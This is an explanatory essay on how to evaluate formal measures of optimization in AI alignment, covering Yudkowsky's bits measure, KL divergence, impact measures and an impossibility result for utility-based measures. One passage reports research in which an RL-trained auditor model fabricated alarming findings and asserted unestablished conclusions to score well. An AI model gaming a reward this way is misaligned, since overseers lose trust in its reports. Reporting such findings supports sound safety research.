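# How to judge whether a formal measure of optimization is useful in alignment research

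## What a formal measure of optimization is

A formal measure of optimization is a formula that assigns a number to how much optimization has taken place, or to how much a system does. In AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what their designers want, optimization is a process that moves the state of the world further up some ordering of outcomes than it would have gone by default. LessWrong, the online forum that hosts most of this literature, lists natural selection and Deep Blue as examples in its wiki entry *Optimization* (2024). Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, optimizes powerfully over chess positions and hardly at all over anything else.

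In *Defining optimization*, the research group Dovetail says that powerful AI systems are dangerous because they can strongly optimize their surroundings. Dovetail also concedes that the field has no accepted formal definition of an optimizing system, though people tend to feel they can recognize one.

The hope that a formula might help comes partly from information theory. In *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel (2023) recall that "information" was a vague word until Claude Shannon showed how to measure it in bits, a single scale that applies across very different settings. They ask whether optimization could be measured in a similar way. It can also be possible to measure something before fully defining it. One commenter on their post gave the example of length, which measures how much of an object there is without settling what an object is.

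### Orderings, utilities and defaults

"Up" only makes sense relative to a ranking. A preference ordering ranks outcomes from worse to better, but it doesn't measure how much better one outcome is than another. If Ana prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water, that is a complete ordering of the three drinks, but it doesn't show whether she prefers tea to coffee slightly or strongly.

A utility function gives each outcome a number, so the sizes of the gaps between outcomes count as well as their order. The gaps matter when outcomes are uncertain. A commenter on MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel's post imagined five states, A to E in rising order, and a choice between two gambles. One gives a 30% chance of B and a 70% chance of D; the other gives a 40% chance of A and a 60% chance of E. The ordering alone isn't enough to tell which is better. If the five states have utilities of 0, 1, 2, 3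 and 4, both gambles have an expected utility of 2.4, which is the sum of each utility times its probability. Changing the utilities can make either gamble better, even if the order of the states stays the same. Raising E to 5 makes the second gamble better, with an expected utility of 3.0, while leaving E at 4 and lowering A to −1 makes it worse, with 2.0.

A utility function has an arbitrary zero and an arbitrary unit, like a temperature scale. Doubling every utility and adding 7 changes no choice between gambles. It also preserves the ratio between any two gaps in utility. If outcomes C, D and E have utilities 2, 3 and 4, the gap from C to E is twice the gap from C to D on any such scale. The arbitrary zero and unit make it difficult to build utilities into a measure of optimization.

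A measure usually also needs a default distribution, or baseline, which gives the probabilities of the outcomes if the optimizer were absent or did nothing in particular. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) describes a single switch that decides whether the world is saved or destroyed, when you don't know which way it points. By default, each outcome has a probability of one half. Someone who forces the switch to "saved" raises the probability of that outcome from one half to one.

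The default distribution describes how a game against Deep Blue would go if nothing were steering the machine's moves, for instance if they were random legal ones. It is easy to confuse this with what a well-informed observer expects, but almost anyone who plays Deep Blue expects to lose because they know how well it plays, and the default leaves that knowledge out.

### The 2008 measure

Yudkowsky, a researcher and writer on AI risk, first described his measure on 13 September 2008 in a post called *Optimization* (2008) and returned to it at more length six weeks later in *Measuring Optimization Power*. He called the quantity optimization power; "the 2008 measure" will do as its name here. To compute it, take the outcome that actually occurred, collect every outcome that ranks at least as high in the optimizer's preference ordering, and add up their default probabilities. Then take minus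 the base-two logarithm of the total:

optimization power of outcome x = −log₂ P(an outcome at least as good as x)

Here P is the default distribution. Yudkowsky's wording was a little more general. He put a measure on the space of possible states, or counted them if they were discrete, and asked what fraction did at least as well as the one achieved. When all outcomes are equally likely by default, the fraction found by counting equals the total probability under P.

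MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel give an example with eight outcomes. Suppose all eight are equally likely by default and a process brings about the second best. Only that outcome and the best one are at least that good, so the default probability of doing this well is 2/8, or 1/4. The score is the negative base-two logarithm of that probability, which is 2 bits. The best outcome would score 3 bits, the fourth best 1 bit, and the worst 0, because every outcome is at least as good as the worst.

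Those scores depend on the default. If the top two outcomes together had half the probability, reaching the second best would score 1 bit instead of 2.

A one-in-a-million result scores log₂(1,000,000), or about 19.9 bits, which Yudkowsky rounded to 20. Each further bit halves the default probability of doing as well. He used the logarithm because the raw odds become unmanageably large. He wrote that you would have to shuffle the letters of a book far more than a trillion times to get a play as good as Shakespeare's.

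The formula extends to actions with uncertain results. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel define an action's optimization power as the average score of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probability given the action. In the example with eight outcomes, an action with an even chance of producing the best or the fourth best scores the average of 3 and 1 bits, which is again 2 bits.

### What Yudkowsky wanted it for

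In September 2008 Yudkowsky was about to write a series of posts on AI, and he expected readers to ask what he meant by "intelligence". He used the first post to set that question aside. He argued that the notion of a powerful optimization process was both necessary and sufficient for discussing AI that could harm or benefit humanity on a global scale. It was sufficient because, if an AI produced a sequence of actions that took over the internet and left every human dead, it would help no one to object that the AI was mechanical and never "really intelligent". It was necessary because a system with only a very weak ability to steer the future can do humanity neither much good nor much harm.

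Yudkowsky also wanted to use the idea of optimization to make predictions. A spectator can be confident that Deep Blue will win without being able to name its next move. But to predict where the balls on a billiard table will stop, you normally have to follow every collision. Yudkowsky proposed that it is useful to call a process optimizing when its result is easier to predict from its goals than from its inner workings.

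The same reasoning should also work in reverse, so that an outcome that would be very unlikely without an optimizer is evidence that one was at work. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* pointed out that this can fail. If you know beforehand that any optimizer present would reach at least 100 bits, then a 10-bit outcome is evidence against an optimizer, even though chance alone would do that well only once in 1,024 tries. The score gives the probability of doing that well without an optimizer, but to weigh the evidence you also need the probability of that particular outcome with one.

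Yudkowsky wrote that nobody will be able to calculate exact optimization powers for the vast majority of real problems. He still called the formula "a gold standard against which to measure", like perfect Bayesian updating (revising every belief exactly as probability theory prescribes), which nobody can carry out either.

Yudkowsky did not offer it as a measure of intelligence either. When the economist Robin Hanson commented that wealth and power also let people reach unlikely goals, Yudkowsky answered that he did not directly equate intelligence with a number of bits of raw optimization power in an arbitrary domain. In his post the next day, which *[SEQ RERUN] Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization* summarizes, he got from optimization power to intelligence by dividing by the resources used, or by the amount of earlier optimization that went into building the system. He could therefore call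 evolution stupid by human standards while admitting that no engineer can build a butterfly, because evolution needed a global ecosystem and an enormous amount of time to produce one.

He also distinguished the measure from how impressive a feat looks. Someone who sees that one short program solves many problems gives credit for writing one program, while the formula, applied to the running program, counts every problem it solves.

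### What counts as a random try?

In *How to measure optimisation power*, the mathematician Stuart Armstrong (2012) looked for an agreed version of the measure. He quoted the LessWrong wiki, which said the 19.9 bits meant a solution so good that it would take a million random tries to match it, and asked what exactly "a million random tries" meant. Neither the phrase nor the number of bits has a definite meaning until someone specifies what is being tried.

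Yudkowsky's example of a Toyota Corolla shows how much the score depends on the space of alternatives. *Optimization* considers all the ways to arrange the car's roughly 10²⁹ atoms. Trying one arrangement per Planck interval, the shortest time with a clear meaning in physics, would take many ages of the universe to produce even a wheeled wagon. One age of the universe holds about 10⁶¹ Planck intervals, so the Corolla scores more than 200 bits. The same post also considers a much smaller space, the thousands of ways to put together the parts of the car's air conditioner. If there are 4,096 ways and only one works, a working air conditioner scores 12 bits. Both figures follow the formula correctly and describe features of the same finished car.

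A third choice is to count as a "try" whatever an ordinary person would come up with without effort. Yudkowsky noticed that people tend to take their own abilities as the starting point, so a solution that looks obvious to a human seems hardly improbable, however hard a chimpanzee would find it. With this choice, many things that look miraculous compared with random noise score close to zero.

Armstrong also objected that the measure records how hard a solution would be to find by chance but not how good it is. An AI might find a solution ten thousand bits harder to reach than the best human answer but only slightly better, and he thought such an AI "is not one to fear".

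Commenters replied that this is a fact about the problem and that the measure should reflect it. One of them supposed that all solutions have a value between 0 and 1, and that half have a value of at least 0.99. One bit of optimization is enough to get a solution from that half, and a hundred more bits can add at most 0.01.

### KL divergence and optimizing systems

Two other ideas need an introduction, because neither works by counting how many outcomes are at least as good.

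KL divergence, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For a new distribution P and an old one Q, take each outcome, compute the logarithm of P divided by Q, and average the results using the new probabilities:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ [P(x) / Q(x)]

If someone tampers with a fair coin until it lands heads 90% of the time, the sum is 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5), or about 0.53 bits. It is 1 bit if the coin always lands heads and 0 if nobody tampers with it. The order of the two distributions matters, since going from the 90% coin back to a fair one gives about 0.74 bits. Machine learning papers mostly use natural logarithms, which give the result in nats (one bit is about 0.69 nats).

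KL divergence does not use a preference ordering. A coin that always lands tails is also 1 bit away from a fair one, whichever side you prefer. If a process always produces the worst of the eight equally likely outcomes, the 2008 measure gives it 0 bits, while KL divergence gives it 3 bits, the same as it gives a process that always produces the best.

The other idea comes from Alex Flint (2020), who started from physics in *The ground of optimization*. He defines an optimizing system as one that tends to evolve towards a small set of target configurations from any point in a much larger set, despite disturbances along the way. One of his examples is a short program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly improving a guess. If someone stops the program halfway and replaces the guess with another number, it still ends up at 1.414 once it resumes. A team of builders that repairs walls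 knocked down overnight also fits the definition, as does a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley.

Flint's definition doesn't require a default distribution or a separate agent that does the optimizing. He looked at how well the system recovers from disturbance, whereas Yudkowsky looked at how improbable the end state was. Flint did not reduce this to one number, but he suggested quantities to measure, such as how many kinds of disturbance a system can absorb and how large those disturbances can be.

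### Training a language model against a reward

Several of the newer measures apply to language models during training. A language model assigns probabilities to possible continuations of a text and writes by sampling from those probabilities. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to each prompt in a batch, and a reward function scores every answer. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring answers less probable. The cycle then repeats with new prompts.

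Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, ran a small version of this. They trained a model on multiple-choice arithmetic for 100 updates. Each update used 16 new questions, and the model answered each question eight times, for a total of 12,800 answers. Their method compares the answers to the same question. If two of the eight are right, those two score above the group's average, and the update makes similar answers more likely.

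The reward is the score that training pushes up. It is a proxy for what the designers want, and a model can score well without doing what they want. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained an auditor, a language model that investigates other models for hidden bad behaviour. One of their first rewards scored how concerning the findings were, and another scored whether the auditor identified a behaviour that the researchers had planted. Under these rewards, the auditor fabricated alarming findings or stated conclusions it had not established. Rosu and Wang got better results by having a judge compare two investigations of the same target.

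When developers train a model to increase reward, they often add a penalty that grows with the KL divergence between that model and the starting model, to limit how far it drifts. The starting model serves as the default distribution.

### The measures by date

- 2008: the 2008 measure, Yudkowsky's optimization power in bits.
- From 2012: its would-be successors, from Alex Altair's *Mathematical Measures of Optimization Power* (2012) to the 2023 search for a version that uses a utility function.
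- From about 2019: KL divergence in language-model training, as a penalty and later as a measure of how far training has moved a model.
- 2020: Flint's optimizing systems, which he defined by their robustness to disturbance.
- 2024: maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), a measure of how well the hypothesis of a goal predicts a system's behaviour, compared with random choice.
- 2026: the selection term of the Price equation, a 1970 formula from evolutionary biology that Soubki and colleagues applied to language models in November; a related framework followed in December in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026).

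## Four tests for a measure, and what counts as passing

Judging one of these measures requires first specifying the formula and what its supporters claim it can do. The 2008 measure and KL divergence can give the same process very different scores, so a success for KL divergence doesn't show that the 2008 measure works. Supporters may also claim different uses for a formula, and one that helps researchers think may be useless for monitoring a model. In *Four ways an impact measure could help alignment*, Matthew Barnett raised this problem for impact measures, which are formulas for how much an AI changes the world. He suspected that some critics were faulting them for failing to do something they were never meant to do.

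Issa Rice and David Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, sorted out a similar muddle. They looked at the theoretical research of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit where Yudkowsky works, which tries to understand in general terms how agents reason and pursue goals. They found four different claims in circulation about what the research was for:

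- Incidental utility: it turns up some things that help with safety.
- Deconfusion: nobody can align advanced AI while still badly confused about concepts such as agency, and this research reduces the confusion.
- Precise specification: it can produce a theory exact enough to build an aligned agent from the ground up.
- Prediction: it can produce a theory exact enough to predict roughly what any agent will do, even one whose inner workings nobody understands.

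The same claims can be made for measures of optimization, and they set very different standards. A measure has incidental utility if it leads to one useful idea, while a measure meant to predict has to work on systems its inventor has never seen. The objections also differ. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, expected MIRI's theories to stay too imprecise to build on. Daniel Dewey, a program officer at the funder Open Philanthropy, thought that even precise theories might be too demanding to apply to a practical AI system. Even if both are right, the research could still have some incidental use.

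The next step is to identify the informal alternative, which is the ordinary way of making the same point without the formula. A measure is only worth having if it does something this alternative can't. For Deep Blue, "it nearly always wins" may be all anyone needs. For the small training run by Soubki and colleagues, the alternative might be "100 updates on arithmetic questions".

The next step is to apply the four tests: whether the measure has cleared up a confusion, whether proved results depend on it, whether anyone can compute it for real systems, and whether it has changed a safety decision. Whenever a measure seems to pass one, the counterfactual check is whether the insight, result or decision would have been the same without it. A simple way to check is to replace the number with the informal rival and see whether the argument still works. Citations often fail this check immediately,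 because a paper can cite a formula in its introduction and never use it again.

### Clearing up a confusion

"Deconfusion" is MIRI's term for becoming able to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense", as Nate Soares (2018) put it in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*. He gives the example of infinity. At ten, he wondered how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, and what would happen if you subtracted infinity from both sides, which seems to give 8 = 0. The best mathematicians of 1700 were just as confused, but by twenty Soares had learned the concepts that later mathematicians worked out, and he no longer made such mistakes.

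The example suggests checking whether people who didn't help invent a measure can use it to avoid a mistake, since deconfusion can pass from one person to another.

Soares's example of success is logical induction, MIRI's method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. He readily admitted that machine learning researchers don't use it. He was excited because a few years earlier nobody at MIRI could write down any theory of how to do this, even in principle, and by then they could.

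Soares was less satisfied with the concept of optimization. He wrote that if someone pushed him to explain what he meant by the word, he would need to be careful to avoid talking nonsense. His colleague Yudkowsky had published his measure ten years earlier, in 2008. It may have clarified something, but evidently not enough for Soares.

This test is hard for outsiders to apply. Soares conceded that people would have to judge MIRI's progress mostly from abstract arguments, with only weak support from concrete demonstrations. He also noticed that such insights usually sound obvious once stated. The usual standards for judging research don't help much either. Alex Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations: not really math, not really science*, wrote that his own work fits neither the standard picture of science, where people trust a theory because it predicts new observations, nor that of mathematics,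 where a theorem doesn't have to reflect reality.

The best evidence is therefore a text that contains the mistake, a later one that avoids it, and some sign that the measure led to the correction. An author's report of feeling less confused is some evidence, but a bad theory can also make people feel less confused.

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap gave a more detailed account of explication, his term for replacing a vague concept with an exact one. *Methodology*, a supplement to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Carnap, lists his four criteria. The new concept should be similar enough to the old one to keep many of its intended uses, and it should be exact. It should also be fruitful, meaning that it helps people state general laws or connect the subject to theories that already work. The last criterion is simplicity, which is used to choose between candidates that do equally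 well on the other three.

Carnap did not mean these tests as necessary or sufficient conditions, and he accepted less similarity to the original concept when something else mattered more. For example, biologists stopped counting whales as fish because the new classification served their research better. KL divergence may need the same allowance, because it can give a high score to a process that always produces the worst outcome. That hardly matches what people mean by optimizing, but the measure could still be fruitful. Under Carnap's method, a vague concept also has no single correct replacement, so two measures can both be good for different purposes.

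Carnap's work on confirmation is an example of a pass. When scientists say that evidence "confirms" a theory, they can mean either that the theory is probable given the evidence or that the evidence has made it more probable. If evidence lowers a theory's probability from 0.95 to 0.9, it confirms the theory in the first sense but not in the second. Carl Hempel had shown that several plausible-looking principles about confirmation together imply that every statement confirms every other. Carnap traced this absurd result to a mixture of the two meanings, since some of the principles concerned the first and some the second. Plain words are enough to state the distinction, but the formulas let him check which meaning each principle went with.

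The philosopher Peter Strawson objected that replacing a concept in this way changes the subject instead of solving the problem. Carnap answered that many philosophical problems come from the vagueness of ordinary language and disappear when that vagueness is removed. Strawson's worry still applies to a measure of optimization. Someone who starts out afraid of an AI that steers the world, and ends up measuring the improbability of an outcome in bits, should check that the measure still addresses the original concern.

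Alignment researchers don't seem to have applied Carnap's criteria to measures of optimization. The criteria help explain why it counts for little when a researcher lists the properties a measure ought to have and finds a formula that has them, as is common. This shows that the measure is exact, and that it is similar to the informal concept if the list was a good one, but not that it is fruitful. A proof that no formula can have all the properties on a list, like one from 2023, may do more to clear up a confusion.

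Carnap first asked whether the old concept was too vague for the purpose at hand. If it wasn't, he saw no need to replace it.

### Supporting a proof

John Wentworth's *Why Agent Foundations?* (2022) gives the best-known argument that alignment needs exact definitions. He begins with Goodhart's law, the tendency of a proxy to stop being a good one once somebody optimizes for it. In a story he retells, Soviet planners rewarded a factory for the number of nails it made and got tiny, useless ones. When they rewarded total weight instead, they got lumps of steel.

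Wentworth thought some definitions escape this. His example is an electronic device that leaks radio signals. Its designers make sure the leak has zero correlation with the signals inside, but a clever adversary still recovers information using more elaborate statistics. Suppose the internal signal is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and the radio leaks its square. The correlation is zero because the cases −1 and 1 cancel out, but anyone who picks up a 0 knows the signal was 0. The mutual information, which is the average number of bits the leak reveals about the signal, is about 0.92. If the designers had reduced the mutual information to zero, no adversary could have learned anything about the signal from the leak.

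Wentworth calls a definition that holds up under this kind of pressure a "true name". He argued that with true names for optimizers and goals, researchers could check a trained system for an optimizer with an unintended goal. His "acid test" is to prove, "both empirically and mathematically", that whatever satisfies the definition also has the other properties people expect of the concept. In a reply to comments on *Why Agent Foundations?*, he gave the example of force, whose definition physicists trust largely because force equals mass times acceleration in experiment after experiment.

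He also admitted that people sometimes manage without true names. Competitive markets and reputations solved the nail problem long before anyone had a mathematical theory of markets. But people got markets and encryption wrong many times, often disastrously, and he doubted that alignment would allow as many attempts.

To pass this test, a measure of optimization must appear in a theorem that connects it to something people already cared about. A theorem about the formula's own properties is not enough. Shannon, whom MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel invoked as a precedent, made the same distinction in his own work.

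Claude Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, wanted to measure the uncertainty in a choice among options with known probabilities. He set three requirements. The measure should change continuously with the probabilities, it should grow with the number of equally likely options, and it should add up correctly when you split one choice into stages. He proved that only one formula meets all three, apart from the choice of unit:

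H = −Σ p log₂ p

Three options with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 have an entropy H of about 1.46 bits. You can also make the same choice in two steps. The first step, between the 1/2 option and the other two, has an entropy of 1 bit. Half the time you then choose between the other two, with odds of 2 to 1, and that step has an entropy of 0.92 bits. Half of 0.92 is 0.46, so the total is again 1.46 bits.

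Shannon wrote that the "real justification" of his definitions would lie in their implications. He called the theorem "in no way necessary" for his theory, even though the theorem seems to show the value of listing the properties you want.

Shannon's entropy, H, has implications for long messages. Suppose a source produces the letters A, B, C and D with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, so that H is 1.75 bits per letter. There are 4ᴺ possible messages of N letters, but Shannon proved that for large N nearly all the probability falls on about 2 to the power 1.75N of them. A fixed code with two binary digits per letter needs 2,000 digits for 1,000 letters. If you write A as 0, B as 10, C as 110 and D as 111, you need only 1,750 on average, which could save a telephone company money. No code that preserves every message can do better. Shannon also proved that each noisy channel has a capacity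 in bits per second, and that engineers can make errors as rare as they like below that rate but not above it.

For optimization, the equivalent would be a theorem that turns a number of bits into a guarantee or a minimum resource requirement. It might show that a system below some score can't cause a certain kind of catastrophe, or that no training run can reach a given score without a certain amount of data. Soares asked for one version of this in 2018, a "loophole-free" way to put an upper bound on the optimization inside an optimizer.

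The 2008 measure already has a modest meaning of this kind, since you can work out from the score how many random tries it would take on average to match a result. But this only restates the definition, and no one builds a dangerous system by drawing outcomes at random.

The comparison also tends to hide that the default distribution is harder to estimate than Shannon's probabilities. You can estimate how common E is in English by counting, but the default distribution often describes a world without the optimizer, which nobody can observe. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* said that working out this distribution is "the entire problem, basically". A taco is easy to get in Berkeley and hard to get in a desert. A default distribution that captures this already contains most of what you wanted the measure to explain, namely what makes some tasks harder than others.

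### Getting numbers for real systems

A measure passes the third test if someone computes it for a system that people actually train or use, without knowing the answer beforehand, and then confirms the result in some other way. Many computations fail this test because the answer was never in doubt. If a formula gives a strong chess program a higher score than a program that plays random moves, that is a reasonable check that the formula isn't broken, but it doesn't show that researchers can learn anything new from it.

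Researchers have a lot of freedom in choosing the default distribution, as the Toyota Corolla example showed. Someone who wants a particular answer could keep changing the default until they got it, so researchers should commit to a default before they see the result.

Even a very good definition can be hard to compute, as Wentworth's commenters pointed out. One objected that nobody can ever confirm that mutual information is zero. If you toss two independent fair coins three times and each lands heads, heads, tails, the mutual information estimated from those tosses is about 0.92 bits, even though the true value is zero.

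Wentworth replied that Goodhart's law is a problem of generalization, not approximation. Suppose a proxy is never more than 1 point away from the true value of any option. If you pick the option with the highest proxy score, say 90, its true value is at least 89. No other option scores above 90, so none has a true value above 91. You lose at most 2 points, however hard you optimize. A proxy is dangerous when it is close to the true value in familiar cases but far from it in others.

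The commenter answered that a finite sample from a system you can't see inside doesn't give you that kind of bound either. Another commenter pointed out that engineers usually know how their equipment works and can use enough lead to keep the leak within a tolerance.

An approximate measurement of optimization is fine if someone can say how wrong it might be. That is difficult when the error comes from the default distribution, because there may be no sample from it.

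### Changing a decision

The last test is whether a developer, regulator or funder acted differently because of the measure. A lab might have delayed a release or stopped a training run. Mentioning the measure in a safety policy or plotting it on a dashboard doesn't count if nobody acts on it. The measurement must also come before the decision, because people sometimes find a number to support a decision they have already made.

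Funding can mislead in a similar way. In April 2019 the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to reduce risks to humanity's future, gave $30,000 to Alex Turner, a PhD student who worked on impact measures. Oliver Habryka, who recommended the grant, wrote in the fund's *April 2019* report that work on impact measures was "very unlikely to result in much concrete progress" on the core problems of alignment. He backed Turner for starting on an important problem before mastering all the background, writing up his ideas clearly, and asking for feedback early. Habryka asked readers not to take the grant as an endorsement of impact measures.

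This case is not quite a clear failure of the counterfactual check, because Habryka also said that he probably wouldn't have recommended the grant, or at least one so large, if other researchers he trusted hadn't been excited about impact measures. Their opinion of the measures, rather than any measurement, affected his decision.

### The argument over impact measures

Turner (2019), in *Best reasons for pessimism about impact measures*, quoted Habryka's doubts about such measures and asked what lay behind them. He distinguished the worry that the problem might be too hard to solve from the worry that even a full solution might not be much use. He then spent five minutes listing reasons himself. Developers under competitive pressure would be tempted to skip a safety measure that required extra computing and training time. And if people knew how to build powerful AI but not how to align it,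 the first person to set the impact limit too loosely, or to drop it, could ruin things for everyone.

He also quoted Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, who questioned whether a solution would help. Christiano expected the world to "drift off the rails" over months or years, as AI changed it faster than people could follow. He couldn't see in what sense this would involve more "objective impact" than the future everyone hoped for.

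Other researchers answered on LessWrong, where the question appeared as *Best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures*. One said that splitting a problem in two only helps if you can solve the parts separately. If researchers already had a solution to alignment, they would probably use an impact measure in implementing it, but working on impact measures separately didn't seem to bring that solution closer. Another noted that any computer that does important work gives off heat, which moves air molecules and eventually changes the weather. People then do things at different times, meet different partners and have different children. A measure that ignores these effects but still registers the changes people care about seems to need something close to a human way of describing the world.

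Victoria Krakovna, who also works on AI safety, shared the concern about irrelevant physical effects. She added that a measure that ignores hard-to-predict effects might give an AI a reason to cause harm in unpredictable ways. But she didn't think an impact measure had to be independent of human values, only that it had to be easier to get right than teaching an AI human values in full. Researchers had mostly tried impact measures in gridworlds, which are tiny simulated environments made of squares, and she suggested moving up to Atari games to learn more.

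Shah thought it was hard for an impact measure to be objective, meaning independent of human values, while also preventing every catastrophe and leaving the AI able to do useful things. A measure that stops the AI from doing anything easily meets the first two goals. But curing a common disease would change the world enormously. To allow that and still prevent an equally large disaster, a measure would have to distinguish good changes from bad ones, which depends on human values. Shah thought researchers had aimed for objectivity and safety and had mostly not addressed usefulness.

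KL divergence has the same difficulty. It uses no preference ordering, which makes it more objective than the 2008 measure but unable to distinguish good changes from bad ones.

Turner came to agree with much of the pessimism about using impact measures to restrain advanced AI. He still defended the research, now mainly as deconfusion, and pointed to what it had taught him about why agents with many different goals might seek power. He later added a warning to the post making this case, because it had treated reward functions as specifying an AI's goals, which he now considered a misconception.

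The argument didn't settle whether impact measures would matter, but it showed how the claim being tested can change. Impact measures began as a way to make an AI safe, and Turner ended up seeing them as a way to think more clearly. That change is fine, but the new claim needs its own evidence, and failing to establish the original claim still counts as a failure.

### Weighing the results, and how long to wait

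Which tests matter most depends on what the measure is claimed to do, so adding up the passes would be a mistake. If a measure is recommended as a way to warn of dangerous models, it has to work on real systems, and a beautiful theorem can't compensate for failing there. A measure recommended as an aid to thought may never need to produce a number.

Changing a decision comes closest to what people ultimately want from a measure, but the new decision can be wrong. A lab that becomes less cautious because of a low score is worse off if the score means nothing. So a changed decision counts in a measure's favor only if there is independent reason to trust the measure.

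Clearer thinking has the opposite weakness, because it improves safety only after many other things happen. Rice and Manheim report Shah's objection that such theories of change have too many steps, each with its own assumptions. For example, an insight might have to lead to a method, the method has to work, a lab has to adopt it, and it has to keep working on more capable systems. If each step has a 70% chance of succeeding, given that the earlier ones did, the chance that all four succeed is about 24%.

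A measure could also pass every test and still do harm. Rice and Manheim note that Wei Dai stopped researching decision theory partly because he worried that the work might advance AI capabilities.

The hardest thing to judge is how long a measure might take to prove useful. Soares warned that an insight may take five or ten years to lead to new ideas, and that those ideas are very difficult to foresee. He compared MIRI's work to Michael Faraday's notebooks on electricity and magnetism, which were of little use to most scientists until James Clerk Maxwell reduced them to a few equations. Archimedes did useful work in calculus thousands of years before people could easily teach it.

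These examples are encouraging, but people chose them knowing that the work had succeeded. Notebooks whose ideas were never developed by someone like Maxwell are forgotten. Soares's argument also leaves little time to wait, since he wanted clear concepts before anyone built AI smarter than humans. Shannon's readers didn't have to wait, because he proved the main implications in the paper that introduced the measure.

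Ten years seems a fair time to wait before counting a lack of results against a measure, and that lack should count for more if capable people have tried to use the measure and given up than if nobody has tried. By that standard, it is far too early to expect a lab to have acted on the Price equation measure, which researchers have only just begun to apply to language models. MEG is two years old, so researchers should at least be computing values with it. The 2008 measure is eighteen years old, but Yudkowsky said from the start that nobody would be able to calculate it exactly for most real problems, so it is fairest to judge it by the confusions it has cleared up and the theorems that depend on it.

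## Has a measure cleared up a confusion?

In *What is optimization power, formally?*, a forum poster looked up every reference to optimization power listed in the index of Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and found no definition. The closest passage related it to a rate of change and "recalcitrance", which the poster found just as vague. A formal measure should have its best chance of passing the first test on this question of what "optimization" means.

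MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel tried to find a formal measure of optimization, as Shannon had for information. They finished *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (May 2023) without a formula they liked. In *Optimisation Measures* (August 2023), they stated exactly what they wanted from a measure and proved a result suggesting that no measure can provide it.

### Seven properties that don't fit together

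Their measure takes three inputs: the default distribution, the distribution of outcomes that an action produces, and a utility function. They wanted it to have seven properties:

- Continuity: a tiny change in the probabilities or utilities makes only a tiny change in the score.
- Invariance under positive scaling: multiplying every utility by the same positive number leaves the score alone.
- Invariance under translation: so does adding the same number to every utility.
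- Zero for unchanged expected utility: an action scores zero if it leaves expected utility where it was by default.
- Strict monotonicity: of two actions, the one with the higher expected utility gets the higher score.
- Convex-linearity: if you toss a coin to choose between two actions, your score is the average of their scores (a weighted average, if the coin is biased).
- Interesting and not weird.

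The two invariance properties are included because a utility function's zero and unit are arbitrary. Convex-linearity comes from the analogy with Shannon entropy, which is an average over individual outcomes. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel wanted single outcomes to have scores too. They considered "interesting" the most important property and the hardest to formalize, meaning that the measure should lead to insights that are hard to reach by thinking about utilities directly.

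The first six properties leave almost no choice. Convex-linearity means that an action's score is the average score of its possible outcomes. So the measure gives each outcome a number, and you average those numbers using the action's probabilities, which is exactly how a utility function works. Strict monotonicity then requires the new numbers to rank every gamble in the same order as the original utilities. By a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, two utility functions that rank all gambles identically can differ only in their zero and their unit. The default has to score zero, which settles the zero. That leaves

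score = (expected utility with the action − expected utility by default) / unit

where the unit can depend on the default and the utility function but not on the action.

The search for something like information had led back to expected utility, which MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel called negative evidence about the whole approach. This doesn't quite prove that an interesting measure is impossible, because "interesting" has no formal definition, and they admitted that some clever choice of unit might still produce one.

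The first six properties also need an exception that the post doesn't make. If any utility function is shrunk towards zero, invariance under scaling keeps the score the same as it shrinks. But at zero the agent is indifferent to everything, so no action can change its expected utility and every action has to score zero. No measure can therefore be continuous there. Excluding such agents fixes the problem without affecting the conclusion.

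### Three outcomes worth 0, 3 and 4

The 2008 measure has both invariance properties and convex-linearity, but it fails continuity, strict monotonicity and the requirement that it be zero when expected utility is unchanged. The counterexample in *Optimisation Measures* has three outcomes, equally likely by default, with utilities of 0, 3 and 4. One action always produces the middle outcome, so its expected utility is 3. Another has an equal chance of producing the best or the worst outcome, so its expected utility is 2.

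The middle outcome scores −log₂(2/3), or 0.58 bits, because two of the three outcomes are at least as good as it. The best outcome scores 1.58 bits and the worst scores 0, so the gamble averages 0.79 bits and gets the higher score, even though it is the worse action.

The default, picking an outcome at random, has an expected utility of 2.33 and averages 0.72 bits. The sure thing has the highest expected utility, followed by the default and then the gamble. The order is reversed under the 2008 measure.

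The proof helps explain why. Averaging bits over chance outcomes treats the bits as utilities. The outcomes are worth 0, 3 and 4, but the averaged measure treats them as worth 0, 0.58 and 1.58. The middle outcome is nearly as good as the best in utility but closer to the worst in bits. Yudkowsky's basic formula doesn't have this problem because it scores an outcome that actually occurred. He had also suggested in *Measuring Optimization Power* that a utility function might make it possible to score an action with uncertain results.

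Continuity fails for a related reason. When the best outcome is certain, the score is 1.58 bits. Gradually raising the middle outcome's utility from 3 to 4 doesn't change the score until the two outcomes tie, when it drops to 0.58 bits.

Strict monotonicity may not be desirable, however. One commenter imagined someone who wants to maximize income and can either take a menial job or rob a person at gunpoint and get away with it. If the job pays more, strict monotonicity implies that taking it requires more optimization than the robbery. One of the two authors replied that it was very reasonable to want a measure of how difficult a result is to achieve. The opposite intuition is that only useful optimization deserves credit, so your ability to rob banks may not be very impressive if you neither enjoy it nor make much money from it.

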